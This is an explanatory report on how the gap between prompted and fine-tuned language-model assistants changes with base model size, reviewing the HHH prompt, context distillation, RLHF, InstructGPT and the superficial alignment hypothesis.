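# How the gap between prompted and fine-tuned assistants changes with base model scale

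## What is the gap between a prompted and a fine-tuned assistant?

A large language model starts out as a *base model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers call this stage pretraining. A base model can write fluent prose, code and exam questions, but it is not yet an assistant like ChatGPT. Developers can turn it into one in two ways. They can prompt it, which leaves its weights unchanged, by putting text before the user's question that makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further, changing its weights, until it answers helpfully without such text. The fine-tuned assistant is usually better. How much better appears to depend on the base model, and that dependence bears on the larger question of how much of what an assistant can do comes from pretraining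 and how much from later training.

### Two routes to an assistant

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a base model a question and nothing else. The model was the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). They showed it a short piece of Python code and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four options, lettered A to D, and did not choose among them. This is a reasonable way to continue the text, since a question about code followed by four options looks like an exam paper, but it is useless as an answer. They picked the example to make their point, and they add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half of the time, so the model did not simply lack the knowledge to answer.

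*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists how a base model usually responds to a question when it has no assistant prompt. It repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background to the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to the training task, since GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

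Prompting relies on *in-context learning*, which *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes as learning from examples without changing the weights. The best-known early case is the "HHH prompt" from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It contains fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The user's question then opens a fifteenth conversation, so the most likely continuation is a reply in the same manner. According to Askell and colleagues, a prompt imposes a prior, while fine-tuning changes the model's expectations about the underlying data. In other words, the prompt indicates which of the many kinds of document in the training text the model is continuing,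 and fine-tuning changes how common each kind is expected to be.

Developers call all the training that follows pretraining and shapes behaviour *post-training*. Its classic form is the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Hired contractors wrote good answers to user requests, and the model trained on these, still by predicting the next token; the dataset held about 13,000 requests. Then comes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the reward model r minimises

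−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Finally the assistant itself writes answers to new requests, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise

r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ).

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model. The subtracted term penalizes drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and optimizing too far for its score produces high-scoring answers that read badly.

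Post-training has grown considerably since then. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three main components: SFT, preference training (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last is the newest, and it rewards a model for correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics.

*Context distillation* falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues trained a model to produce, without the prompt, the same probabilities it had produced with the prompt. Everything the model learns this way comes from the prompt, but this report counts the technique as training because it changes the model's weights.

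### Measuring the difference

Take a base model of size N and a test, and let bare(N), prompted(N) and tuned(N) be the scores of the base model alone, of the same model with an assistant prompt, and of the same model after post-training. The *gap* is

G(N) = tuned(N) − prompted(N).

The gap is in points of the test, and it is what most comparisons report. A different quantity is the *share closed*, the part of the improvement from training that a prompt delivers by itself:

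S(N) = (prompted(N) − bare(N)) / (tuned(N) − bare(N)).

It is natural to expect the share closed to rise whenever the gap falls. It need not, as some invented scores make plain.

| Invented model | Bare | Prompted | Tuned | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Large | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 56% |

The larger model has the smaller gap, yet the prompt does a smaller part of the work. The reason is clear once one rewrites the gap as

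G(N) = (tuned(N) − bare(N)) × (1 − S(N)).

The gap is the whole gain from training multiplied by the fraction of that gain that the prompt misses. In the example, the gap shrinks because the whole gain falls from 3.0 points to 1.8, even though the missed fraction rises from 33% to 44%. The bare model improved, which left less for either method to add, but a reader who saw only the gap would conclude that prompting had caught up. A test with a maximum score can produce the same pattern, because strong tuned models score too close to the maximum to improve much.

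Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers in pairs. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to bare GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a prompt 71% of the time. The bare model therefore wins 15% of its comparisons with InstructGPT and the prompted model wins 29%, while InstructGPT would win 50% against itself. This leaves a gap of 21 points between the prompted and tuned models, and means the prompt closes 40% of the gap between the bare and tuned models. Both numbers depend on the prompt and the requests used. The prompt won a small competition in which two authors each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and more effort might have found a better one. The requests came from customers who had written them for an early InstructGPT, which, as the authors concede, probably puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

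The share closed is the more informative of the two measures, but it is easier to distort because it requires a fair score for the bare model. That score depends on the decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.2, a seven-billion-parameter base model, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a strong language model grades from 1 to 10. When they always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, the model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no prompt. With URIAL, a fixed prompt of rules and three styled examples, it scored 7.00. At many other settings the bare model scored much lower, while the tuned version's score changed little. A study that uses poor decoding settings for the bare model will therefore credit the prompt with gains that better settings would have produced without it.

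### What "scale" can mean

In the formulas, N is the number of parameters. In discussion, people often use "larger" and "stronger" loosely to mean two other things. One is the amount and quality of the pretraining data, since a developer can train a network of the same size on more or better text. The other is the model's generation. A 2025 base model usually differs from a 2023 one in data, architecture and training method, whatever its size.

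The gap can differ substantially between models of the same size. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B have the same number of parameters. In the MT-Bench scores that Zhao and colleagues collected, averaged over both turns, the older base model scores 6.67 when prompted with URIAL and its tuned version scores 6.85, a gap of 0.18. The newer pair scores 6.27 and 7.64, a gap of 1.37. The change of base model doesn't explain all of this increase, because Mistral also released a new tuned version, and the tuned score rose by more than the prompted score fell.

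To isolate the effect of parameter count, a comparison must stay within one family of models trained on the same data by the same method. Askell and colleagues used a family of seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens from the same mixture. All seven had the same vocabulary, context length and width-to-depth ratio. Not every commercial family is this uniform. The prompt and post-training recipe must also stay the same at every size, or changes in them could alter the gap.

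Newer base models may not be fully "bare", because their training data may include the output of other language models. If that output includes assistants' answers, the base model has already been trained on some assistant behavior. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) is one of the few works to consider this when choosing models. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, because outsiders cannot rule out such training for Llama and Mistral.

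### From a shrinking gap to superficial post-training

The gap matters beyond engineering because it seems to support a general thesis about where a model's abilities come from. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this thesis the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, meaning post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has learned to continue forum threads, exam papers, news reports and much else. On this view, post-training selects from these the format of a helpful reply. The paper argues that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Its own model, also called LIMA, has 65 billion parameters and was tuned on only 1,000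 examples.

OpenAI described this idea before it had a name. In January 2022, it wrote that its fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting, and noted that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states a strong version of the idea, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

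Add the observations about scale, and one gets an argument that runs as follows:

1. As base models get stronger, the gap between the prompted and the tuned assistant shrinks.
2. A prompt adds little to a base model. It changes no weights, so what the prompted assistant can do, the base model could already do.
3. Therefore, as base models get stronger, post-training contributes less and less to what the assistant can do.

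The argument is attractive, and there are a number of places where it could go wrong.

The gap may not shrink in the relevant sense. It may shrink in absolute terms while prompting recovers a smaller share of the gain from fine-tuning, or it may shrink across model generations but not across sizes, or only on one kind of test. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early evidence came mainly from chat, where the changes a model needs are mostly cosmetic, and leaves open what happens with reasoning. On mathematics, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the difference between base and tuned models narrows with parameter count. But it counts a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeds, which gives an erratic model more credit than a user would.

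A change in either the base or the tuned model can also narrow the gap between them. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares model sizes within three families, using a ratio that relates the models' uncertainty about a text to that of human writers. Between the smallest and largest models, the ratio changes by at most 0.13 for base models and by 0.26 to 0.82 for tuned ones. Base and tuned models become more similar as size increases, and nearly all of the change is in the tuned models. The ratio doesn't measure an assistant's quality, but a gap in quality could narrow in the same way.

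A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but 4,600 words of example conversations, which somebody had to write, carry information about what people want from an assistant. Judging the claim that a prompt adds little therefore requires a way to measure how much it adds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis has no precise definition, and that its defenders have variously pointed to the few examples, the few changed parameters or the mere prompt needed to adapt a model. It proposes measuring all of these on one scale, the length in bits of the program that adapts the model.

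Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Equal scores on one test do not mean equal ability on others, and a prompt that matches older post-training may not match newer methods. Lambert thinks the hypothesis fails because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it does better on a range of reasoning tests, and developers are spending a growing share of their compute on such training. The answer may also differ between parts of post-training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to isolate the superficial part and finds that it is large, especially for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but not the whole.

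Finally, "bounded by pretraining" is a weaker claim than "contributes little", which is the claim the argument needs. A base model may perform far below the limit set by its pretraining. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions with most of the pretraining unchanged. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find something similar. Pretraining makes strong scores possible, but reaching them can require a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to adapt the model, and post-training shortens that program by several orders of magnitude. Whether this makes post-training superficial depends on whether easier access to existing abilities counts as a contribution, or only new abilities do.

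## Do assistant prompts hurt small models and help large ones?

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues reported that the HHH prompt lowered their smaller models' scores on two tests of Python programming and raised the scores of their two largest models. The effects on their other tests were weaker, and some did not depend on model size. None of their tests compared a prompted model with one trained with RLHF.

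### The coding tests

The seven base models have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had built any tests, and did not optimize it for those tests. None of the prompt's sample conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

The team wanted to know whether a model becomes less capable when it is made to act as an assistant. A loss of capability is called an *alignment tax*, and a gain is called an *alignment bonus*. The two programming tests were HumanEval and QuixBugs. HumanEval gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic checks determine whether the code works. QuixBugs was originally a set of faulty programs to repair, but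 the team converted it to HumanEval's format.

The smaller models did significantly worse on both tests with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The prompt therefore starts to help somewhere between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues plot these results as curves without a table of scores, so the direction of the effect is better documented than its size.

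Before these tests, Anthropic had trained each base model on a further 100 billion tokens of Python, a little over two passes through a 45-billion-token collection. The researchers take the large models' gains as a sign that these models could still read the English in the prompt after this training. The small models may have lost some of that ability. The researchers note that larger models forget less during further training, and a small model that had forgotten some of its English would do badly with 4,600 words of it in front of a programming problem.

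The problem's wording also differs in the prompted test. The user asks for help with a function, and the assistant begins its reply by saying that it has tested the code and knows it is correct. In the training text, working code presumably follows such a claim more often than it follows a bare function header, so some of the large models' gain could come from that sentence rather than from the fourteen conversations. The decoding settings are another source of uncertainty, because the team had not optimized them and knew they were not the best for a single attempt. The Mistral scores above show how much such settings can change a base model's results.

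Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the effect more cautiously. In the introduction they write that large models perform at "roughly the same level with or without the prompt", and in their list of contributions they report "small and sometimes positive effects" on large models. These statements fit the coding results if we read the improvement as a finding about two coding tests and the lack of a serious loss in performance as the general finding.

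The Lambada results are the reason for the caution. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the team presented each passage as the draft of a story that the assistant is telling the user. The prompt lowered scores slightly, and the drop did not depend significantly on model size, so the largest models did worse too. The official version of Lambada has stray spaces and odd punctuation, and a model's score changes much more between that version and a tidy one than it does when the prompt is added or removed. The team found that the prompt did not narrow the difference between layouts.

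### Behaviour by model size

To measure behaviour, the team wrote about fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and about as many for other qualities, some two hundred in all. A comparison consists of a request q and two finished answers, one of them better. The model writes nothing. It passes if the better answer a has the higher value of

I(a, q) = log [ P(a|q) / P(a) ],

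which measures how much more probable the request makes the answer. Dividing by P(a) matters because a long answer has a low probability whatever its quality, simply because it contains more tokens.

Larger models did somewhat better on these comparisons even without a prompt, because the authors did not try to separate good behaviour from general capability. With the prompt, accuracy was higher and improved more with size. The prompt also improved harmlessness scores even though it contains no refusals, which is the paper's best evidence that a large model picks up more from the prompt than the behaviour shown in its examples. Still, the two people who wrote the prompt also helped write the comparisons, and recognizing the better of two answers is easier than producing a good one. The models scored best on honesty, which the authors found ironic because the same models made things up when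 people talked to them.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, designed so that larger models would do worse. Context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights, slightly improved the largest models' scores, and larger models then seemed to be more accurate than smaller ones. Prompting with examples from TruthfulQA itself helped much more, so Askell and colleagues infer that the test does not pose a difficult alignment problem.

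To measure toxicity, the team took 1,000 sentence openings from a public collection, half of them labelled toxic, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. A separate classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Without a prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. The HHH prompt reduced toxicity significantly on the non-toxic openings. It also reduced toxicity on the toxic openings, and this reduction was greater at about 12 billion parameters than in smaller models.

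The prompt looks less helpful for small models when the same samples are scored in two other ways. The first measure is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations of each opening, averaged over openings. The second is how often a continuation scores above 0.5. On toxic openings, the prompt lowered both measures for the larger models but raised them for the smaller ones. This reversal resembles the one on the coding tests, and it appears in models that had no extra training on code. Both measures are noisy and do not vary smoothly with size. The prompted models also had an advantage unrelated to the fourteen conversations, because the request explicitly asked for a non-toxic ending. The team also had to stop these models from writing the user's next line, because they tended to add a cheerful thank-you from the user, which lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt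 did.

Contractors talked to pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in all. The 800-million-parameter model beat the 200-million one in 66% of their comparisons, the 3-billion model beat the 800-million one in 60%, and the 13-billion model beat the 3-billion one in 66%. But the 52-billion model beat the 13-billion one in only 55%. The researchers converted these results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters and then barely change.

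Askell and colleagues do not believe that their two largest models are equally capable. They attribute the similar ratings to the raters, who were crowdworkers with brief instructions and a financial reason to finish quickly. If that explanation is right, raters who can hardly tell a 52-billion-parameter model from a 13-billion-parameter one may also miss the difference between a good prompted assistant and a better fine-tuned one. The gap measured by such raters would then shrink at large sizes even if the real gap did not.

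Every model in these conversations had a prompt, since a bare base model would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The ratings therefore show that prompted assistants improve with size, but not that the prompt helps large models more than small ones.

### Context distillation

The model has to process this long prompt with every request, and the prompt uses up most of the 8,192 tokens that these models can read at once. Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting, which the team illustrated with a counting example. If a model's prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If the model is instead fine-tuned on that list, it becomes very confident about counting, but it does not predict that a new text will begin with 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that it is in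 the middle of one.

Context distillation trains for the second effect. Let C be the prompt, X a piece of ordinary text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) || p_θ(X) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in the text, each possible next token contributes the original model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the new model's, and D_KL is the sum of these contributions. It is zero only when the new model, without the prompt, predicts exactly what the original predicted with the prompt.

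The team placed the prompt before text samples, half of them ordinary pretraining data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on these and, at each position, stored the probabilities of its fifty most probable tokens, with all other tokens grouped into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of every size on these stored probabilities. This complicates comparisons by size, because a small distilled model has learned to imitate the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, and its scores don't measure how the prompt would have affected the small model itself.

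Distillation worked about as well as prompting on many, but not all, of the tests. The two methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts and caused similar small drops in performance on Lambada. Contractors preferred the distilled models to prompted models of the same size in 46% of comparisons, at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. Distillation did better than fine-tuning on the conversations in the HHH comparisons, but much of that advantage disappeared when the team also put two short conversations before each question.

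### Why size might matter

According to Askell and colleagues, small models do worse with the prompt "presumably because they are confused by it", while larger models recognize the framing it implies. The prompt's fourteen conversations show a courteous, competent assistant, and a model that infers this character can continue it in situations the conversations never cover. The researchers were not surprised that this works better in larger models, because earlier work had found that in-context learning improves with scale.

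The results on harmlessness and toxicity support the explanation for large models. The explanation for small models is a guess, and the Lambada results count against it. If a long prompt confused small models in general, it should have lowered their Lambada scores more than those of large models, but the drops were about the same. The cause may be specific to the coding tests, either the wording of the request or the extra training on Python.

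The team doesn't report testing small models with an equally long but irrelevant text or with a much shorter prompt, either of which could have shown whether length is the problem. They did try a prompt with a single conversation, but only on the two largest models, where it won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. For these models, hurried raters found one example conversation nearly as good as fourteen. This fits the idea that large models infer the character from little evidence, but it doesn't explain why the prompt hurts small ones.

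Later work often assumes that the in-context-learning explanation is correct. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), for example, compares two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and describes its results as consistent with literature that finds small models to be inefficient in-context learners. It found that fine-tuning on data enriched with model-written rephrasings and inferences did better at both sizes, so its support for the explanation is indirect.

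### Tests since 2021

The 2021 paper is still the usual reference for how assistant prompts affect capability at different model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various risks and drawbacks of alignment change with scale. It cites only Askell and colleagues for the findings that prompting reduces large models' capability only slightly and that the Lambada tax does not depend on size. Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested shorter assistant prompts on newer base models, usually as a side question in reinforcement learning studies.

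In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten open base models on mathematics problems, with one of two prompts for each model. The more complex prompt used chat formatting, introduced the model as a helpful assistant and asked for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box. In preliminary experiments, models that were weak at following instructions often responded to such prompts with irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. The researchers therefore gave those models a simpler prompt, which labelled the question and the answer and asked for step-by-step thinking.

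In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters needed the simple prompt, while those with 7 billion or more could use the complex one. This size threshold does not hold across families. Llama-3.1-8B and the first version of Mistral-7B also needed the simple prompt, though they are about as large as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' skill at following instructions to synthetic data in their pretraining. If they are right, a size threshold measured in one family means little for others.

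*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two mathematical Qwen base models on the same problems with four kinds of prompt. The first was the question alone. The second used the template with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. That template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks and then answers. The third used Qwen's own chat template with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth was a conventional prompt with four worked examples. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

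| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek user-and-assistant template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Every prompt lowered both models' scores, and each lowered the larger model's by more points. This is the reverse of the 2021 coding result. The larger model's zero was caused by the template rather than a lack of mathematical ability, since the model solved 69% of the problems on one of the five benchmarks without a template.

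Liu and colleagues also gave six models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the DeepSeek template, while the Qwen models answered every time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest model at 685 billion parameters, answered least often without a template. Among these models, the need for an assistant prompt does not decline with size. It seems to depend on whether the pretraining data contained questions followed by answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect Qwen's did.

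Even a large base model with an assistant prompt does poorly on some tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 base models with what they call a highly optimized version of Anthropic's assistant prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model judged whether claims were true and which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, while the 8-billion-parameter model judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Accuracy was often no better than guessing.

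The models already had the ability. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned them on labels the models had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent and predictable from one another, they did as well on two of the three tasks as when trained on correct labels. The third task closely resembles the HHH comparisons of 2021, on which prompted models had done well. The results may differ because the 2021 researchers compared the probabilities of two answers, whereas here the model had to state a verdict. A prompt that makes a model talk like an assistant does not necessarily make it good at judging assistants, even at 70 billion parameters.

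Other recent work concerns prompts for particular tasks, mostly on models that have already had post-training, so it bears only on the general idea that larger models make better use of a prompt. Some of it supports that idea, including *PSD* (2026), which prompted Qwen3 models to organize an agent's memory as structured records. Prompts written for GPT-4.1-mini produced malformed output, so the researchers added stricter format instructions and more examples. These changes improved the 8-billion-parameter model's output, but the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters continued to fail.

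*Strategy-Induct* (2026) finds the opposite for detailed instructions on how to approach a reasoning task. Instructions written by GPT-4o raised Llama 3.1's scores by 7.88% at 8 billion parameters, 5.33% at 70 billion and 3.95% at 405 billion. The paper's explanation is that smaller models depend more on explicit guidance. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), which tested five models on one task, adding two examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27.

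The effect of a system prompt can also depend on the programming language. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model given three examples solved 18% of Java problems with a minimal system prompt and 34% with one that included a request for reasoning. The choice of system prompt made no significant difference to the same model's results on Python.

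Much of the conflicting evidence can be reconciled if a prompt helps when it supplies something that the model can use and does not already have. Very small models cannot use a complicated format, so they gain nothing from it. Large models may already have a good approach to a reasoning task, which leaves less for instructions to add. The benefit of a prompt could therefore rise with model size and then fall, with a peak that depends on the prompt and the task. This would explain why a 2021 sweep that ended at 52 billion parameters found a rising trend and some later sweeps found a falling one. It remains a conjecture, because no one has tested it across a full range of sizes with an assistant prompt.

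### The missing comparison with RLHF

Suppose that the 2021 trend is real and general. It would still not show that the gap between prompted and tuned assistants shrinks. Askell and colleagues measured prompted(N) − bare(N), the gain from the prompt at size N. The gap depends on the gain from training as well:

G(N) = (tuned(N) − bare(N)) − (prompted(N) − bare(N)).

The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models shrinks with scale only if the gain from the prompt grows by more than the gain from training. Suppose that on some test a prompt lowers a small model's score by 4 points and RLHF lowers it by 2, while a large model gains 3 points from the prompt and 8 from RLHF. The prompt has gone from harmful to helpful, as on the coding tests, but the gap has widened from 2 points to 5. The prompt's change as a share of RLHF's is misleading for the small model, because both changes are negative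 and the share comes out at 200% when the prompt lowered the score twice as much.

The paper contains no RLHF-trained assistant to compare with the prompted one. Its closest substitute is a model fine-tuned on the HHH prompt. The finding that prompting can beat fine-tuning applies to very small datasets like the prompt's fourteen conversations, not to the tens of thousands of demonstrations and rankings used to train InstructGPT. The researchers did not expect prompting to be enough. They called its effect modest relative to the whole problem of alignment, and they worried that a prompt can only make a model imitate some blend of its training text, never exceed it. They also warned that the low alignment tax for prompting did not imply a low tax for more intensive methods. Anthropic later found that RLHF also hurt small models and helped large ones, as Canale notes, so we cannot assume that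 the gain from training stays constant while prompting improves.

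## Does fine-tuning also work better on larger models?

A prompt that works better on larger models narrows the gap only if the benefit of fine-tuning grows more slowly with model size. In 2021 and 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each used one recipe to fine-tune models of several sizes. On a number of tests, fine-tuning, like prompting, helped the larger models more.

### Small models that lose from training

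In April 2022, four months after the HHH prompt appeared, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which reports the results of RLHF on the same family of base models. Crowdworkers talked to an assistant and chose between two answers at every turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices for RLHF. They skipped the usual first stage, supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and started from models into which they had already distilled the HHH prompt.

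To measure how this affected capability, the team averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. On zero-shot tests, where the model gets each question without worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average and raised the averages of the 13 and 52 billion parameter models. The change from loss to gain came at about 10 billion parameters. On few-shot tests, where worked examples come before the question, the two large models scored the same with and without RLHF.

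These results compare tuned models with the bare base model, so they measure the gain from training, tuned(N) − bare(N). If a handful of examples makes the large models' gain disappear, as in the few-shot result, training had probably helped them recognize what kind of answer was expected, which the examples show just as well. Bai and colleagues write that one might hope a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as an untuned model does with them, but that their assistants were very far from this. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, RLHF made up a little less than half of the difference between the untuned model's scores with and without examples. A large base model given examples from the test could therefore outscore the tuned assistant without them, although such examples teach the model how to answer the test rather than how to act as an assistant.

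Google had found a similar reversal the year before, using only supervised fine-tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence or to judge whether a film review is positive, and trained a model called FLAN on them. To test whether a model had learned to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested each model only on groups it had not trained on. For the comparison by size, they trained on seven groups and tested on three others: factual questions, commonsense reasoning, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse.

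Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly forty training tasks may use up a small model's capacity and leave it worse at everything else, while a large model has room to learn both the tasks and the general habit of following instructions. Bai and colleagues instead cite earlier findings that larger models learn more from fine-tuning and forget less of their previous training. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with these data, because both predict that a small model will lose abilities that fine-tuning didn't cover.

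Some of the contrast in Anthropic's results may come from how the experiment was run. Nearly all the feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text of the kind that small models write, and the small models' training runs were harder to keep stable. Listing the options explicitly in the multiple-choice tests also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. But OpenAI's results show the same reversal on at least one test. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models gave more truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 did, except at 1.3 billion parameters, where the model trained with their full recipe did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The benefit of RLHF on TruthfulQA also grew with size in Anthropic's models.

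On the coding tests, the HHH prompt hurt smaller models and helped larger ones. Training also went from hurting to helping somewhere in the same broad range of sizes, so the change is not unique to prompting.

### Which assistant do people prefer?

Anthropic's crowdworkers also compared the RLHF models with context-distilled ones, which behave similarly to prompted models, so these comparisons come close to measuring the gap itself. Bai and colleagues converted the workers' choices into Elo scores and describe the curves for the two kinds of model as "roughly parallel". Both kinds improve with size, and the gap between them stays about the same. Because a constant Elo gap means a constant win rate, workers prefer an RLHF model to its distilled counterpart about as often when the models are small as when they are large.

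The paper contains an explanation for this. Let π₀ be the model before reinforcement learning and π the model after it. The divergence D_KL(π || π₀) measures how far training has moved the model. If training makes a small change δ to the probabilities, the divergence grows in proportion to δ², because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. The reward grows in proportion to δ, since nobody had optimized the starting model for it. So

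reward gained ≈ s × √D_KL(π || π₀),

where s is a constant. The team's training curves follow this relation for much of each run, and when one reward model scores all the sizes, the lines are roughly parallel, meaning that s is similar for all of them. Training that moves a small and a large model equally far should then add about the same reward to each, and one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues suggest that one could use this to predict how well a large model will do after RLHF from its starting score and a small model's training curve. They also speculate that, while the relation holds, training may only be concentrating the model on behaviours it already had, rather than teaching it new skills.

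It would be wrong to treat the parallel curves as precise, and several features of the comparison may hide a narrowing gap.

The small distilled models may be better assistants than small models with the actual prompt would be, because their teacher was the 52-billion-parameter model. The small RLHF models were trained on feedback about large models' answers, which probably made them worse. Both effects would make the gap at small sizes look smaller than it is. Decoding settings also matter. In 2021 the team used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. They dropped it for every model in the new comparison because the RLHF models did better without it, and the distilled models' scores were closer together than the prompted models' scores had been in 2021. The team names the sampling change as the main difference between the two experiments, but adds that the workers or their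 expectations may also have changed.

The raters may have caused an error in the opposite direction if, as in 2021, they missed subtle differences between large models' answers. In the new study, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

OpenAI's experiment used an actual prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and had contractors compare every model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Unprompted GPT-3 did worst, followed by prompted GPT-3, the SFT models and the RLHF models. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to unprompted GPT-3 at all three sizes, and at the largest size it beat the prompted model by the 21 points calculated earlier. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was prompted.

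That last result sets a minimum for the gap at the smallest size. If tuned(1.3B) is greater than prompted(175B), then

G(1.3B) = tuned(1.3B) − prompted(1.3B) > prompted(175B) − prompted(1.3B).

Fine-tuning the smallest model helped more than making the prompted model over a hundred times larger. This doesn't show whether the gap grows or shrinks between these sizes, because the fine-tuned assistant also improves with size, and the result would be the same however much it improved.

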